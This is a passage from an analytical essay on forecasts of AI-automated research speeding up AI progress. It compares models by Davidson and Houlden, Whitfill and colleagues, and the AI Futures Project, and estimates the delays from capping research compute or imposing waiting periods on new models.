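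These odds come from three uncertain numbers. The first is the speed-up when AI takes over, with an assumed range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8. If the pace stayed at eight times normal, a year would bring eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress.

The second is the return to research, *r*. In their model,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

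where *p* allows for the diminishing returns to more researchers working at once. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If *r* were 0.7 and *p* were 0.3, each doubling would take 9% longer than the last. Starting from the same eightfold speed-up, the company would make only about two years of overall progress in the year.

The third is the distance to the limit of what software can do, which they put at a gain of between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress needs a 10¹⁰-fold gain. They assumed that the first AI to automate research would take 10²⁸ operations to train. If 10²⁶ is enough, developers have already achieved a hundredfold of the gain, and the remaining range is 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Ten years of progress in one year would then be less likely, but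 three years of progress in one year would still be possible at nearly any point in the range.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that σ is 1. If it were 0.71, with equal weights on labour and compute, research could never go more than 5.7 times as fast as today, just short of the sixfold pace needed to fit three years of progress into one. If σ were 0.83, the limit would be 32 times, but reaching the twentyfold pace needed to fit ten years into one would take about 100,000 times today's labour. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody stops to understand the results or check that the new models are safe. But they expect compute to keep growing in reality, which would make progress faster than they calculate.

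Davidson separately estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, a range that falls between these odds. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, that gain would take five years.

Forecasters without a stake in any of these models gave lower odds. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 8%. METR now puts Anthropic's pace at about double, with three years left, and would not be surprised if it had already tripled. The 8% therefore looks too low, although one company's measured pace is weaker evidence about the whole field.

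### Superintelligence within a year

In the November 2026 essay discussed earlier, Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The argument depends mostly on an assumption about how the pace of progress will change. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. If it stays at that pace, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months, the year will bring a little over four years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, nearly eleven. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to tell these cases apart, and nobody knows how many years' worth of progress at the old rate superintelligence would take.

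Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. The tenfold uplift behind it is very uncertain, partly because it assumes that only labour has sped up. If Anthropic needed much more experiment compute to reach its present pace, it would need still more to keep accelerating, and getting it would depend on suppliers and builders as well as on better models.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Some forecasters expect a chip shortage to matter much more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, the time horizon would double every 262 days instead of every 131.

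This is a strong claim because it can hold only if slower growth in compute would also slow the arrival of better methods, which account for much of AI's progress, about 3.5-fold a year by the paper's own estimate. It also implies that the time horizon would stop growing if compute did, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect progress to be fastest in that situation.

The argument starts from the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon from 2019 to 2025. To test part of it, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate, although the families used different algorithms. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers with fewer chips would find fewer algorithms, because the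 comparison did not vary how many chips researchers had.

They then applied the rule to a projection of OpenAI's compute and found long delays in some cases. For example, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

Anthropic's pace of progress recently doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against a strict version of the rule. But its spending on research compute rose faster than its old trend, so the rule could still hold for total compute.

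Longer lead times may slow the growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. There is little sign of this slowdown so far. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, which is faster than 2.2-fold even after allowing for cheaper chips. But the longest delays in the estimate apply to clusters far larger than any that exist now.

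### A cap on research compute

If AI research depends on chips, companies could deliberately slow AI progress by limiting the share of chips that research gets. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their chips, have an outside auditor check the figures, and then cut the share used to make models more capable. That share includes experiments, preparing training data, training runs, and running AI systems that help with any of these. The companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research.

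They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A three-step calculation from other published figures gives about the same answer.

The first is the size of the cut. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company today, 66% of compute goes to making models more capable, including a small amount spent on customer use that later becomes training data. A fall to 15% would cut that share by a factor of 4.4.

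The second step is to estimate how much the cut in compute slows research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Speed therefore rises with compute to the power of 0.7, and a 4.4-fold cut makes the same progress take about 2.8 times as long. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because the company keeps the models it has already trained and can still improve its methods with fewer experiments.

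The delay also depends on how much time was left before the explosion. If the explosion would otherwise have come in August 2027, seven months after the cap began, it would instead come nearly twenty months after the cap began, a delay of about thirteen months. The table shows how the delay changes with the importance of compute.

| Time the same progress takes with a tenth of the compute | Time it takes under the 15% cap | Delay if seven months were left |
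|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times as long (the guess of the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*) | 1.4 times as long | 3 months |
| 5 times as long | 2.8 times as long | 13 months |
| 10 times as long | 4.4 times as long | 24 months |

The researchers' guess in the first row was about their own work with less compute. It probably leaves out some of the damage from running fewer AI researchers and doing smaller training runs, so it may understate the effect of a cap on compute.

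The delay also depends on how close the explosion is. If it were eighteen months away instead of seven, the delay in the middle row would be almost three years. A one-year estimate therefore depends as much on assuming that the explosion is near as on assuming that chips matter.

A cap on research's share of compute still allows the amount to grow. If a company's total compute tripled every year, after about sixteen months its researchers would have as much as they had before the cap. Cheating could weaken the cap sooner. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, research could use 21% instead of 15%.

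Other restrictions have much smaller effects in the AI Futures Project's model. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median delays.

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
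|---|---|---|
| Wait 60–90 days before each new model helps with research | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A company that postponed a pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. In this model, access to chips for everyday research matters far more than the date of any one training run. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) suggests combining a cap on research compute, which would slow research immediately, with waiting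 periods, which have longer-lasting benefits.

All these estimates of delay come from one group's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The model also badly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic this autumn.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasters disagree most about what happens to research when labour grows but the number of chips does not. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, 900 times as much labour makes software progress eight times as fast. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, progress on fixed hardware eventually stops. Neither past data nor Anthropic's acceleration shows which view is right, because labour and chips grew together.

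Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's contribution grows faster than research gets harder. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each extra ECI point has so far raised research effort too little for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain from each point has recently been rising, and they extend that rise into 2027. Both calculations can be right for the periods they cover if the rise continues. If the gain per point levels off, progress could stay at double its old pace for years rather than keep accelerating.

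Assumptions about money and construction cause less disagreement over 2027 than over later years. A company that automates its research next year will mostly use chips it has already ordered, while one that needs until 2030 will likely face several years of slower spending growth first. A small difference in how fast AI improves could therefore shift the forecast by many years, because a company that just misses the early date would have to continue with a chip supply that grows more slowly.
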